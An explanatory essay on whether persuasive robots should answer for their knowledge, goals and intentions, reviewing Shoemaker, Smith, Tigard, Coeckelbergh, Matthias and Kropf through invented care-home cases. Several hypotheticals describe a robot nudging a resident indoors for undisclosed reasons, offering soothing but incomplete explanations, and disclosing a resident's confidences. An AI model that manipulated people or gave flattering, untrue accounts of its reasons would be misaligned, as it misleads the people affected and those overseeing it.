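# Should robots that seem to have human-like agency have to answer questions about themselves?

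## What is being proposed, and what do accountable and answerable mean?

An artificial agent is a robot or software system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, whether or not it has a mind. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes recent systems that plan procedures of many steps, break broad goals into smaller ones, use tools and choose what to do with little human supervision. Someone who talks with such a machine can easily come to feel that it has beliefs, wants and intentions. That impression is called apparent agency, and the term leaves open whether the machine really has them. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is sometimes correct to credit a machine with beliefs, intentions and wants, provided one does so conservatively.

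Some writers hold that a machine which makes this impression should have to answer questions about itself. The proposal has three parts:

- **Which machines:** those that seem to form goals of their own and that persuade people.
- **What they must do:** answer, themselves, when a person questions them.
- **What about:** what they know, what they are trying to achieve and what they intend to do.

The first part requires both that a machine seem to have aims and that it persuade people. A chess program meets only the first condition, since it seems to want to win but talks nobody into anything, and a billboard meets only the second. The worry is about a machine that meets both, because its words can move a person towards an aim that the person cannot see. Conversation alone adds to that power. According to a piece in Motherboard, the technology magazine, a very simple early chatbot called ELIZA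 drew sensitive personal information out of its users with polite and persistent questions. The piece also describes a human-like body as a means of persuasion.

The third part also needs a distinction between goals and intentions. A goal is a state of affairs the machine works towards, and an intention is a plan it has adopted to get there. A person may be content with the goal but object strongly to the plan.

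### An invented example

Suppose a care home has a robot with a human face and voice. Late one November afternoon a resident, Mrs Adler, puts on her coat to walk in the garden. The robot tells her that it is cold out, that her daughter often rings at about this time, and that it would be a pity to miss the call. Mrs Adler takes off her coat and sits down. Then she asks the robot, "What do you know about me? What are you trying to achieve? Why did you say that? What will you do next?"

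Nothing terrible has happened, and the robot may have spared Mrs Adler a fall. But she cannot tell whether it mentioned her daughter because a call was likely or because her daughter's name had kept her indoors before, or whether its aim was her safety or an easier evening for a short-staffed home. Three of her questions match the proposal's three subjects: knowledge, goals and intentions. Her other question, why the robot said what it said, connects these subjects, since a full answer would include the knowledge and the goal that led the robot to say it.

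Her difficulty differs from an older worry about such machines. The World Economic Forum (2016), in an article on companion robots for patients with dementia, pointed out that some vulnerable people take the machine for an animal or a person, and asked whether the designers mean to deceive them. Mrs Adler may know that she is talking to a machine, but she would still want her answers.

### Where the demand comes from

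No single author seems to have made the combined demand, but parts of it appear in different sources for different reasons. McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, argued that a robot needs certain facts about its own state of mind, and he sketched fragments of a logical language for representing them. His reason was that without such facts a robot could not cope with the everyday world or do the tasks people give it, not that anyone was entitled to an answer.

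By 2017 the argument had turned to whether machines should have to explain themselves to the people who rely on them. Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* reported a dispute between David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Peter Norvig, then head of research at Google. The reporter paraphrased Ferrucci as saying that machines have to defend themselves. "I need an explanation," Ferrucci said, and he wanted to be able to critique it. Norvig thought that nobody should expect this of future intelligent computers, since people are bad at giving the true reasons for their own decisions.

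Norvig's premise that people misreport their reasons is fair, but it supports less than he concluded from it. It is a reason to check what people say, but nobody thinks it means we should stop asking them. Ferrucci was thinking of the user who must act on the machine's advice and then defend the decision. Kris Hammond of the company Narrative Science made a related point about Amazon's Alexa, which at the time forgot each question before the next one came. He told Axios that people need to be able to challenge a machine, or they would only be listening. Conversational systems no longer have that limitation. Still, all these remarks concern a machine that gives clever advice without showing how it reached it, rather than one that forms goals or talks people into things.

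*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (Tigard, 2021) comes closest to the present proposal. It defines technological answerability as the capacity to recognise human demands for answers and to respond accordingly. Tigard has in mind devices that people interact with directly and often. In one of his examples, a robotic assistant dims the lights in an elderly woman's house. She asks why, and it replies that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at 19:00. The example involves only dimming a light, and although Tigard finds reasons for building this capacity into some devices, he says explicitly that he is not arguing that people should hold technology responsible in this way. Kropf, in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, applies answerability to care robots and distinguishes its subjective side, the actor's reasons and justifications, from its objective side, which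 concerns whether others can comprehend them.

### Three kinds of responsibility, or one

Moral philosophers also use "answerable" as a technical term, and they dispute its meaning. David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that people use three distinct conceptions of responsibility. Suppose a human carer, rather than a robot, had talked Mrs Adler out of her walk by mentioning her daughter.

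The carer's act is attributable to him if it expresses his character or commitments, in which case Mrs Adler may think him kind or manipulative. On Shoemaker's definition, a person is answerable if others may assess and respond to the reasons he takes to justify what he did. A person is accountable if he is liable to sanctions for flouting the demands that define a relationship. These sanctions range from an expression of resentment to public shaming and worse.

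Shoemaker later tied each kind of responsibility to something that people care about in one another. Talbert (2016) sets out the scheme in a review of Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins*. Attributability responses assess a person's character and typically take the form of admiration or disdain. Answerability responses assess judgement and go with pride and regret. Accountability responses assess a person's regard for others and go with gratitude and anger. To be answerable in this sense, a person must be able to say both what spoke for the act and why she did it instead of not doing it, which requires that she could see the force of the reasons against it.

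The evidence for distinguishing these kinds of responsibility comes from people who seem to qualify for one but not another. A psychopath's cruelty may belong to his character and earn disdain, but he may not be open to the kind of criticism that answerability involves, because he cannot see other people's interests as reasons. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may judge too poorly for criticism of her judgement to be fair, yet still be able to feel what she has done to someone, so anger at her still makes sense. Talbert doubts some of this. He observes that most people who call a psychopath cruel also disapprove of him, partly for the judgements he is disposed to make.

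In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), a reply to Shoemaker's original article, Angela Smith argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She defines being morally responsible for something as being "open, in principle, to demands for justification regarding that thing." The words "in principle" allow for cases in which nobody is in a position to demand a justification, as long as the demand would make sense. It makes sense only for things that reflect the person's own evaluation of reasons. Nobody can justify their height, for example, so "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for a causal explanation.

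Smith's argument against a separate category of accountability uses one of Shoemaker's own examples. Every year George gives his wife Martha carnations, which she dislikes, and every year he misses her hints. Martha is privately disappointed but seeks no sanction, so Shoemaker counts George as only answerable. When George turns out to have had several affairs and Martha swings a golf club at him, Shoemaker counts him as accountable. In Smith's version of the first story, Martha loses patience and tells George, with evident resentment, that she does not like carnations. Smith asks how George can now bear a different kind of responsibility when only Martha's reaction has changed, and in her view the affairs call for a harsher response because they are worse.

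This counts against any account in which the other person's reaction determines the kind of responsibility. It is a weaker objection to the cases in Shoemaker's later book, where the people themselves differ in what they can understand or feel.

If Shoemaker is right that answerability and accountability are separable, a robot could, at least in theory, be answerable for what it does without being a fit target for anger or punishment. Smith's view rules this out, because it holds that anything truly answerable is open to moral criticism as soon as it breaks a moral norm. On that view, a robot that could never deserve criticism would be producing answers without being answerable. Mrs Adler's "why did you say that?" would then resemble the question about height, because it would be a request for causes worded as a request for reasons.

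Smith is explicit that being answerable for something does not by itself make a person open to criticism for it. Suppose a nurse in the same care home locks the garden door one morning, and Mrs Adler asks her why. The nurse says that there is ice on the steps and that she will unlock the door once somebody has put down grit. She owed Mrs Adler an answer and gave a good one, and she did nothing wrong. If she had locked the door to save herself trouble, she would have been just as answerable, but also to blame.

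Baum and colleagues tie answerability even less closely to fault. Under their "strict moral answerability", the human who sets an AI agent to work is answerable for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. They imagine the head of a research group whose software secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If the software rudely turned down a journalist, the group's head would presumably owe the journalist an answer even if she had set it up with care.

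### Answering to somebody

Political scientists and lawyers mostly use "accountable" to describe an arrangement between two parties, but definitions vary. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. The political scientist Mark Bovens gives a narrow and much-used definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He calls the two parties the actor and the forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and judge the replies, and the actor may face consequences.

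The philosophers ask whether it would make sense to demand a justification, while Bovens asks whether anyone is in a position to demand one and act on the reply. A dictator is therefore answerable in Smith's sense for every order he gives, even though he is not accountable to anyone in Bovens's sense.

Bovens, in *Public Accountability*, allows the forum to be a specific person as well as a body such as a parliament or a court, so Mrs Adler could be one. She can question the robot and judge its replies, but it is harder for her to impose consequences on it. She can refuse to speak to it again or complain to the manager, though any consequences of a complaint would fall on the home rather than the robot.

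Cranefield and Oren want software agents and robots to take part in such relationships, and they illustrate this with a fictional earthquake. A robot carrying supplies arrives hours late, and the human operator demands an account. The robot says that it gave way to a rescue robot and then met a hazard that was on no map. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot answers that its rules allowed a request only when the latest map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for earthquakes. The exchange has Bovens's explanation, questions and judgement, but the operator improves the rule instead of punishing the robot, and it is hard to see what punishment would add.

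### Four demands that sound alike

People who want robots to be "accountable" may want any of several things, and the care home could agree to one and refuse the rest.

The smallest proposed requirement is that the robot disclose it is a machine. A badge on its chest would be enough, but Mrs Adler could not learn from the badge why the robot mentioned her daughter.

An explanation of the output goes further. The home might give her a page explaining that the robot weighs the risk of falls after dark and picks the remark most likely to keep a resident indoors. The page can come from a technician or a log file, and it need not be very technical. Tigard imagines a listener asking a music app why it played a new band. The app replies either that she liked similar music before or that a record label paid to reach listeners like her. Both replies are short, and the second would change how she views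 the recommendation.

Answering follow-up questions differs from giving a fixed explanation because the person asking decides where the conversation goes. That person might ask, "Why my daughter, and not the cold?" or "Would you have said it on a day when she never rings?" A fixed explanation doesn't contain answers to these questions, which are close to the "instead of" questions that Shoemaker considers central to answerability.

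An opinion piece in Undark (2026) argues that an AI agent can generate reasons and simulate regret but cannot bear a sanction, repair the damage or apologise, and that treating it as a moral person tempts institutions to hand their own answerability to a bot. That is a good objection to letting a robot's reply close the matter, but not to Mrs Adler's asking. Under the proposal, robots would have to give explanations and reply to follow-up questions, which does not depend on punishing machines or making them persons in law. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law can give a machine's agency legal effect without granting the machine personhood.

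For most of these demands, it also matters who answers. In direct answering, the robot responds to the person who asks. In proxy answering, a human being or an organisation, such as the manager or the manufacturer, responds on its behalf. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Tigard discusses, assigns the task to human beings because he thinks only they can give reasons. Tigard prefers a direct exchange for some devices, because people live with the devices themselves. A home could provide both, so that Mrs Adler would have the robot's answer that afternoon and could ask the manager the same four questions in the morning.

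## Why question the robot and not only the people behind it?

Mrs Adler could put her four questions to the manager instead of the robot. The manager can apologise to her, change the robot's settings or send it back to the manufacturer. Anyone who wants the robot itself to answer has to explain what Mrs Adler would lose by asking only the people responsible for it.

### When the makers have no answer

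Someone who questions only the people behind a robot may not get an answer, because those people may not have one. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, described machines whose makers can neither fully predict nor fully control what they do. With ordinary machines, he argued, people know who is responsible. The user knows what the machine will do from its operating manual, whether printed or simply understood, and accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

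Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Some office towers have lifts that learn the building's traffic patterns and adjust to shorten waiting times. Matthias imagines one that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own program since delivery. There may even be a proof that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it doesn't guarantee a short wait on any particular morning. In another of his cases, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child.

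The makers lose control because of the way such machines learn. An older expert system contains rules that an engineer can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its many connections, so an engineer can test how it behaves but cannot look up why. A machine that learns by trial and error while in service has to make mistakes in order to improve, and Matthias treats those mistakes as a feature of the system, not a flaw in the product. His argument runs as follows:

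- It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, and control includes knowing the relevant facts.
- The makers and operators of a machine that goes on learning in use cannot control everything it does.
- So for some of what such a machine does, it is unfair to hold any of them responsible.

This is the responsibility gap. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, and concluded that moral practice and the law would have to deal with the gap. He did not propose that the machines should answer. He noted in a footnote that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship between people and machines.

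Matthias's argument supports questioning the robot only if people who are not responsible for an act have no answers to give about it, and that is not generally true. The lift's manufacturer can explain why it chose a learning system, what the system is designed to minimise and what warnings went out with it. Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. In Baum and colleagues' example, the head of the research group owes the journalist an answer even though she was not at fault. *Owning Decisions*, a 2024 paper on AI that advises human decision-makers, lists knowledge and control as preconditions of accountability, where the issue is blame or sanctions. Matthias's premise about fairness is also most convincing when blame or sanctions are at issue. It is much less obvious that someone needs control over an act before others may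 ask her about it.

Still, the manufacturer cannot say why the lift passed the 34th floor that morning. Matthias also points out that some machines, such as a car's navigation computer, have better information than the people supervising them. He imagines a Mars vehicle that stores a picture of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how easy it was to cross. If the vehicle drives into a hole, the best explanation may be that the ground looked like ground it had crossed easily before. No engineer on Earth made that judgement, and none could report it without the vehicle's records. Mrs Adler's robot may likewise have learned over several weeks that mentioning her daughter keeps her indoors, without anyone at the home or the factory knowing.

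This is a good reason to give someone access to the robot's records, but an engineer could download them and answer on the robot's behalf. And if the robot's makers cannot read its network, having that network inside it does not by itself enable the robot to read it.

Even a perfect answer would not close Matthias's responsibility gap. If the lift fully explained its decision, the executive would know what had happened but might still have nobody to blame. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), deny that making a system transparent and tracing every cause to its effect would solve the problem. They sort the proposed solutions into three groups, none of which depends on a machine that answers questions. Some philosophers argue that the usual conditions for responsibility hold after all, some say that these cases are accidents for which nobody is responsible, and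 some want to change the conditions.

Explanations may do more good before anyone acts on the machine's advice than afterwards. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) quotes the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio's view that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for dealing with responsibility gaps. But it argues that when a system advises people, avoiding a gap often depends on whether the user can find out why the system made its recommendation. A doctor who learns from a program why it flagged a scan can decide whether to adopt its judgement as her own, and she is the one who answers to the patient.

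### What the affected person can claim

Coeckelbergh (2019) makes a similar division of labour in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. He begins with two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle: a person must be in control of what she does and know what she is doing. He takes the second to include knowing the instrument she uses. A judge does not fully know what she is doing if she relies on a program's estimate that a prisoner will reoffend without knowing how the program reached it.

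Coeckelbergh thinks that most discussions stop there and neglect the prisoner, who may ask the judge why. For him responsibility is a relation between the one who acts and the person whose interests the act touches, whom philosophers often call the "moral patient". He argues, in outline:

- People whose decisions affect someone owe that person reasons when she asks for them.
- The people who develop and use AI make such decisions through it.
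- Only human beings can really give reasons.
- So the people who develop and use AI must answer to those it affects, and they need systems transparent enough to let them do so.

An affected person has a claim to an answer even if she suffered no harm. Mrs Adler therefore has this claim, although she only stayed indoors, and her daughter could ask on her behalf.

Coeckelbergh acknowledges that he assumes rather than argues that only humans can be responsible. He leaves aside whether this is a metaphysical truth or a social convention, and whether a machine can have reasons at all is a separate dispute. Much of his conclusion holds without the assumption. Even if a robot could give reasons, the manager, who chose to put the robot in the lounge, would still owe Mrs Adler her own. The assumption only rules out the robot as a second source of reasons. His argument therefore counts against letting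 a robot answer instead of the manager, but hardly against letting it answer as well.

Coeckelbergh also raised a practical doubt in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. People choose what to mention in an explanation based on what the listener believes and wants to know, and he suspected that AI might not understand social life well enough to do this. Better systems could remove this doubt, but they would not settle whether a machine really has reasons.

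One of Coeckelbergh's own examples suggests that human answers are sometimes not enough. The pilot of a Boeing 737 Max struggles to take control and does not know why the automatic system keeps pushing the nose down. No representative of the manufacturer could explain it to him in time. Coeckelbergh asks whether society should allow automation that acts this fast, because the question "why?" always comes too late. That may be right for high-frequency trading or missile defence, which he also discusses. In a cockpit, the system could instead report to the pilot which sensor reading it is acting on.

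In *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020) went further in starting from the person who asks. They draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that responsibility begins when another person appeals to me, before anyone has worked out who has which capacities. On this view, a carer who hears Mrs Adler's questions ought to respond to her before establishing whose job it is to look after the robot.

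Bruno Latour wanted things as well as people to have a place in politics. Coeckelbergh and Loh take from him the idea that humans must speak for things because things are mute. This idea fits a river better than a talking robot. If a human must speak for the robot too, it must be for a different reason, perhaps that nobody takes responsibility for what it says. Coeckelbergh and Loh are unsure whether machines can be called responsible in any sense, and they present their view as an exploration, not a defence.

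### Tigard's case for asking the device

Tigard accepts that responsibility is a relation between an agent and the person it affects. He objects that Coeckelbergh, having said so, hands the agent's part to somebody else. His own case begins with what the philosopher John Danaher calls the severance problem. Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, welcomes the automation of work, which he considers bad for most people most of the time, but regards the automation of life more generally as a threat to well-being and meaning. As Tigard quotes it, the argument comes to this:

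- To live flourishing and meaningful lives, people need a significant connection between what they do and what happens to them and around them.
- Widely available automation severs that connection.
- So widely available automation undermines people's capacity to live such lives.

Danaher is thinking of achievements, such as finishing a marathon. Tigard extends the point to ordinary activities like finding one's way through a town or remembering a telephone number, which people now leave to their phones. He then extends it again. A device that does things for no reason its user can discover also cuts her off from the world, because she no longer knows why things happen around her. From this he builds an argument of his own:

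- Some devices cut people off from the world by giving no answer when people want to know why they did something.
- In most cases the wish for an answer is psychologically important and worth satisfying.
- Devices with technological answerability could satisfy that wish.
- So there is a reason to build this capacity into some devices.

Danaher's argument is about what people do, while Tigard's is about what they understand. When the robotic assistant explains that it dimmed the lights at 19:00 to help the woman sleep, she learns the reason, but she still didn't dim them herself. She regains the connection with events that concerns Danaher only if she can act on the answer, for instance by telling the assistant to wait until 21:00. Tigard comes close to this point when he notes that people who demand an answer may also want things to go differently next time.

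Tigard draws on McKenna's *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012) to explain why the answer should come from the device and not from a leaflet or a helpline. McKenna compares moral responsibility to a conversation with three stages. In his main example, as recounted in Cogley's (2013) review of the book, Leslie tells her friend and colleague Daphne a joke containing a racial slur. The joke is Leslie's "moral contribution", an act with a moral meaning that others can respond to. In the second stage, "moral address", Daphne calls the joke reprehensible, storms off and later leaves Leslie out of their usual lunch. In the last stage, "moral account", Leslie can offer an excuse or a justification, or admit that she did wrong.

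Tigard calls the stage where someone demands an answer the address, and the stage where the answer is given the account. In the care home, the robot's remark about the daughter would be the contribution that opens the conversation, Mrs Adler's "why did you say that?" would be the address, and the robot's reply would be the account. If only the manager replies, the robot never finishes the conversation it began, and Tigard thinks something morally significant is lost.

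But McKenna's conversation requires much more than an exchange of words. An act has meaning in his sense because of the moral quality of the will behind it. Russell (2017), in another review of *Conversation and Responsibility*, explains that every party must be competent at all three stages, and that a responsible agent must herself be able to hold others responsible. McKenna contrasts Leslie with Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who strokes a woman's hair and cannot understand why she is afraid and screams. Lennie acts badly, but it would be wrong to resent him as Daphne resents Leslie, because he cannot grasp what such a response means.

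Tigard grants that machines cannot reproduce human answerability, but he says that an exchange with them can be worthwhile even if they are not moral agents. That is reasonable, but it means he cannot claim that an exchange with a robot has all the value of the one between Daphne and Leslie. Leslie's reply matters partly because it shows whether she cares what Daphne thinks of her. The robot that spoke to Mrs Adler can still answer her on the spot and give her the chance to ask again.

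### Answers and technical explanations

Many engineers already work on "explainable AI", which Tigard, citing one definition, describes as AI that gives details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand. An explanation that is clear to one audience may not be clear to another, and some systems are hard to follow even for their designers. Tigard asks for something less demanding. If a music app tells a listener that a record label paid for a recommendation, she has a useful answer even without an explanation of the network that produced it.

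A good answer depends on the question. If the owner of a self-driving car asks why its engine cuts out at red lights, it is enough to say that the designers put fuel economy first. Someone whose loan application failed needs an explanation of that one decision, including whether anything irrelevant counted against her. Sometimes people mainly want an acknowledgement. Tigard imagines asking a friend why he always chews with his mouth open. "Because I need to breathe while eating" is accurate but unhelpful, while "Sorry, I have a cold" will usually do.

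With this last example, Tigard allows answers that satisfy people without giving the agent's precise reasons for acting. That is harmless between friends, but it is a serious weakness with a machine that persuades people. Suppose the robot told Mrs Adler, "I'm sorry, I only wanted you to be comfortable." She might be satisfied and still not know that the home was short of staff that afternoon. The music app's reply about sponsorship is valuable because it is true, whether or not the listener likes it. If the reply only had to satisfy the listener, it could have left the sponsor out.

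Tigard stops short of saying that makers must build such devices, and expects the benefit to vary among users. Some people may prefer to put their devices away for a while, and others will never notice that anything has come between them and the world. Some of those who do question their devices may find the answers too superficial.

He also grants that devices able to answer questions might be better at deceiving, which would leave some users understanding less and having less say in decisions than before. To protect users, he suggests keeping a machine's responses recognisably different from a human's. That would stop Mrs Adler from mistaking the robot for a person, but it would not help her if the robot gave a false reason for mentioning her daughter.

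### From a good feature to a requirement

If Tigard is right about the benefits, a care robot that cannot explain itself is a worse product, and buyers have a reason to choose another. This is a reason to design robots that can answer, but laws do not usually forbid a product merely because a better one is possible. To justify requiring robots to answer, one would have to show that the person asking has a right to the answer, or that robots that do not answer cause harm that answering would prevent.

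Matthias calls for legislation to address the injustice of blaming people for what they could not control. Tigard mentions regulation as a source of safeguards for devices that answer, not as a way to compel other devices to answer. Tigard's severance argument describes a harm, but mostly to users who chose the device, and he expects that some of them will not mind it. He does not make an argument from harm to others, which would have to start from what a persuasive machine does to people who cannot question it.

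Of these three authors, only Coeckelbergh gives the asker a right to reasons. He holds that affected people "rightly demand reasons", and he suggests that the law could entitle them to an explanation and not merely to information that AI is in use. But he directs this claim at developers and users. Tigard, the only one who wants the machine to answer, gives the asker no such right. McKenna's model has a place for one, since, as Russell explains, a moral demand presupposes that the person making it has the authority to do so and that the other is accountable to her. Tigard borrows the model's three stages without this part, and he could hardly use it, because he does not think that a robot is accountable to anyone.

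The two views can be combined, although neither author does so:

- People who use a machine in ways that affect someone owe her reasons when she asks.
- In some situations they can give her those reasons, or give them in time, only if the machine itself answers.
- So in those situations they owe it to her to use a machine that answers.

In this argument, the duty belongs to the people who use the robot, and they fulfill it through the robot's answers. The robot doesn't need to have duties, reasons of its own or a place in the moral community. Coeckelbergh says that whatever a technical system can "answer" should serve the answerability of human beings.

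The conclusion is narrower than the original proposal, because someone has to show in each case that human answers would fail. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its makers accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. A healthy patient who receives a frightening result can reasonably ask why, and the clinic may have nobody who can tell her what the program found in the image. In Mrs Adler's case, a manager who has read the robot's records may be able to answer her just as well in the afternoon. At three in the morning, with one carer on duty for the whole building, the robot may be the only one that can answer her, though its reply would meet the home's obligation only if it were true.

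## Can a machine that is not a moral agent answer for its actions?

When Mrs Adler asks the robot why it mentioned her daughter, she wants to hear its reason. A sceptic will reply that it has none. An engineer might be able to trace what caused the robot to produce the sentence, but if the sceptic is right, the home can only give Mrs Adler readings from a machine, which don't answer her question.

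### Causes and reasons

The objection rests on a distinction that the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2021) draws in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* A reason why someone did something is anything that explains it, whereas a reason for which they did it is a consideration they thought favoured doing it. If a man misses a lecture because he overslept, the oversleeping explains his absence, but he did not treat it as a reason to stay away. If he keeps oversleeping and sees his doctor about it, the oversleeping is a consideration he acts on.

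Robots clearly have explanatory reasons, which Sandis finds in the robot's programming and its surroundings at the time. He asks whether robots can also act in the light of considerations, which he thinks matters because machines may come to make important decisions for people.

Smith's account of answerability strengthens the objection, because it holds people answerable only for what reflects their own judgement about reasons. Sceptics can add that a machine's agency at most derives from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. *Machine Intentions* sets out this view in order to challenge it. If the sceptics are right, the reasons behind the robot's remark would belong to the designer. But a designer who has never heard of Mrs Adler's daughter cannot have had a reason for mentioning her, and at most had a reason for building a robot that keeps residents safe.

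Sandis's contrast also has a counterpart inside machines. Suppose a care robot stops in a corridor because its battery is flat. The flat battery explains the stop but plays no part in any decision. Another robot detects that its battery is low, compares the length of its errand with the distance to the charger, and turns back. In this case, the battery level counted in favour of turning back when the robot made its decision. This doesn't prove that the robot took the low battery to favour turning back in the way a person would, but it does show that a robot's behaviour can have different kinds of causes.

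### A character that somebody else designed

Many arguments against robot responsibility rest on a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. Engineers then reply that they will build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) avoid this exchange in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* by granting robots every such capacity for the sake of argument, including emotions and critical reflection on their own values. They claim that the robots might still not be responsible, because of how they acquired these capacities.

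They take the idea from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed until her values match Ann's. Beth now works as Ann does, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant way. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots roughly as follows:

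- A value is not authentically an agent's own if the agent cannot shed it and did not arrange for this itself.
- A robot needs some built-in objective, or it would do nothing at all, not even learn. In a robot that learns by trial and error, this is the reward function, the score that it tries to maximise.
- The robot did not choose this objective and cannot shed it.
- So the robot's responsibility for whatever it does in pursuit of that objective is undermined.

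Learning does not make the robot a moral agent, because the reward function also steers what it learns. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who adopts his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows sick of the killing and ends up a peace activist.

The obvious objection is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of shaping matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. But they also say, following Mele, that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent. This weakens their reply, because evolution gave every infant an aversion to pain that it did not choose and cannot lose. They might answer that a person has many drives and can set one against another, as the mercenary did, but a designer could give a robot several objectives too.

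Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't affect whether a machine can answer for its actions. Someone who finds Beth in her office on a Sunday can fairly ask why she is there, and she can truthfully say that she loves the work, even though it would be unfair to blame her for neglecting her friends. Replying to a later paper by Hakli and Mäkelä, Kropf similarly argues that programming bears mainly on accountability. He also argues that a robot, unlike Beth, had no earlier values for anyone to override. This second argument is weaker, because Mele had already imagined an agent whom a devil creates with its values in place, and had counted those values as compelled.

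### Kropf's framework and the case of NAO

Kropf's own argument relies on an invented case in a nursing home. A resident called Carry amuses a discussion group with stories that another resident, Tom, told her about himself in confidence. Tom feels exposed and is angry with her. The next day NAO, a small humanoid robot that moderates the group, discloses personal information about Tom in much the same way. Tom can obviously demand an explanation from Carry, and Kropf asks whether he can also demand one from NAO.

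He works with seven premises, which he offers as a framework and not as a proof. In plain words:

- P1: An actor is answerable insofar as others may justifiably demand an explanation of what it did and what came of it.
- P2: The demand is justified if the act or its outcome affects other people's interests.
- P3: Other good reasons can justify the demand too, such as the trust that people living together depend on.
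- P4: The explanation gives the actor's own reasons for acting or not acting.
- P5: Such an explanation is different from an objective account of how the act contributed to the outcome.
- P6: How much praise or blame the actor deserves depends on the moral quality of its explanation.
- P7: The explanation may lead others not to blame the actor at all.

Tom's interests suffer equally whether Carry or NAO tells the stories, so P2 holds. P3 holds because NAO has a role in the home, and other residents who confide in it have good reason to ask what happened. On P1, Kropf argues that an "actor" need not be a person, as long as it makes sense to ask why it did what it did.

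He also thinks it doesn't matter whether NAO intended to embarrass Tom. In another of his cases, a robot bumps into a nurse, Ben, who bumps into a patient, Eva, who spills hot coffee on herself. Eva did not see the robot. She may ask Ben for an explanation even though he intended nothing, because asking is the only way she can find out what he intended. If she were allowed to ask only when he had acted intentionally, she would have to know the answer before she could ask.

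That is a good argument about Ben, but he is the kind of being that acts for reasons, so it makes sense to ask him the question even when he had none. The dispute is about whether it makes sense to ask NAO. Kropf admits that his framework may look circular, because a justified demand both makes an actor answerable and shows that it is. He replies that the practice of asking for reasons partly constitutes answerability. That may be true, but then we cannot decide from the practice alone whether to admit a new kind of member.

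The argument therefore depends mostly on P4. Kropf concedes that a robot's act does not reflect a judgement about reasons in Smith's sense, but he proposes NAO's programmed and learned decision structures as a functional equivalent. They guide what the robot does and distinguish between alternatives, and the robot can present them as explanations. He adds that Smith has since set a weaker requirement. In the passage he quotes, a creature need only understand how its activities might affect other people's needs and interests, and judge whether this matters. Kropf thinks current systems can plausibly do some of this in a minimal sense.

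P4 and P5 are hard to keep separate in a machine. Carry's reasons are distinct from the chain of events that led to Tom's embarrassment. But a report of the processes that guided NAO is itself a causal account, limited to the part of the chain inside the robot. Kropf warns that sending Tom to the designers would reduce answerability to causal analysis, and a readout from NAO could do the same. To avoid this, Kropf would have to say which of the robot's internal states count as considerations and which are only parts of its mechanism.

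In Kropf's sample answers, NAO says "I'm sorry Tom" or shows on a display that it didn't mean to make him angry. Kropf accepts that these express no real remorse but thinks they can still serve as answers. They are poor answers because they give no reason for what NAO did. Tom would learn more from hearing that personal stories had kept the group talking in the past, and that nothing in the robot's records marked this one as private.

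### Blame and sincerity

Kropf holds that NAO can be answerable in this limited way without being accountable. Care robots feel no remorse and cannot meaningfully accept a sanction. The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens deny that robots can be answerable, because robots feel no pain and punishing them therefore makes no sense. Kropf replies that this is an argument about accountability. Tom can want to know why NAO told the stories even if he sees no point in punishing it. This distinction is closer to Shoemaker's view than to Smith's, although Kropf starts from Smith and acknowledges departing from her.

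P6 requires an explanation to have moral quality, which means it must be sincere and reflect moral standards that others could broadly accept. If Carry said she enjoys hurting people, her explanation would be sincere but would not reflect such standards. A nurse who accidentally injures a patient and truthfully says he did not mean to and is sorry meets both requirements, even though he broke a standard of care. Kropf thinks robots meet the second requirement fairly well because their designers build in priorities that separate, for example, giving the right medicine from doing harm.

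Sincerity is a harder requirement to meet, and Kropf uses the word in a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a robot is sincere if what it says reliably expresses the processes that guided it. In the strong sense, a speaker must be able to reflect on its reasons, endorse them and be morally committed to what it says. Kropf thinks care robots may be sincere in the weak sense but lack the capacities for the strong one. He can therefore write both that robots cannot currently meet the requirement and that they may satisfy a minimal version of it.

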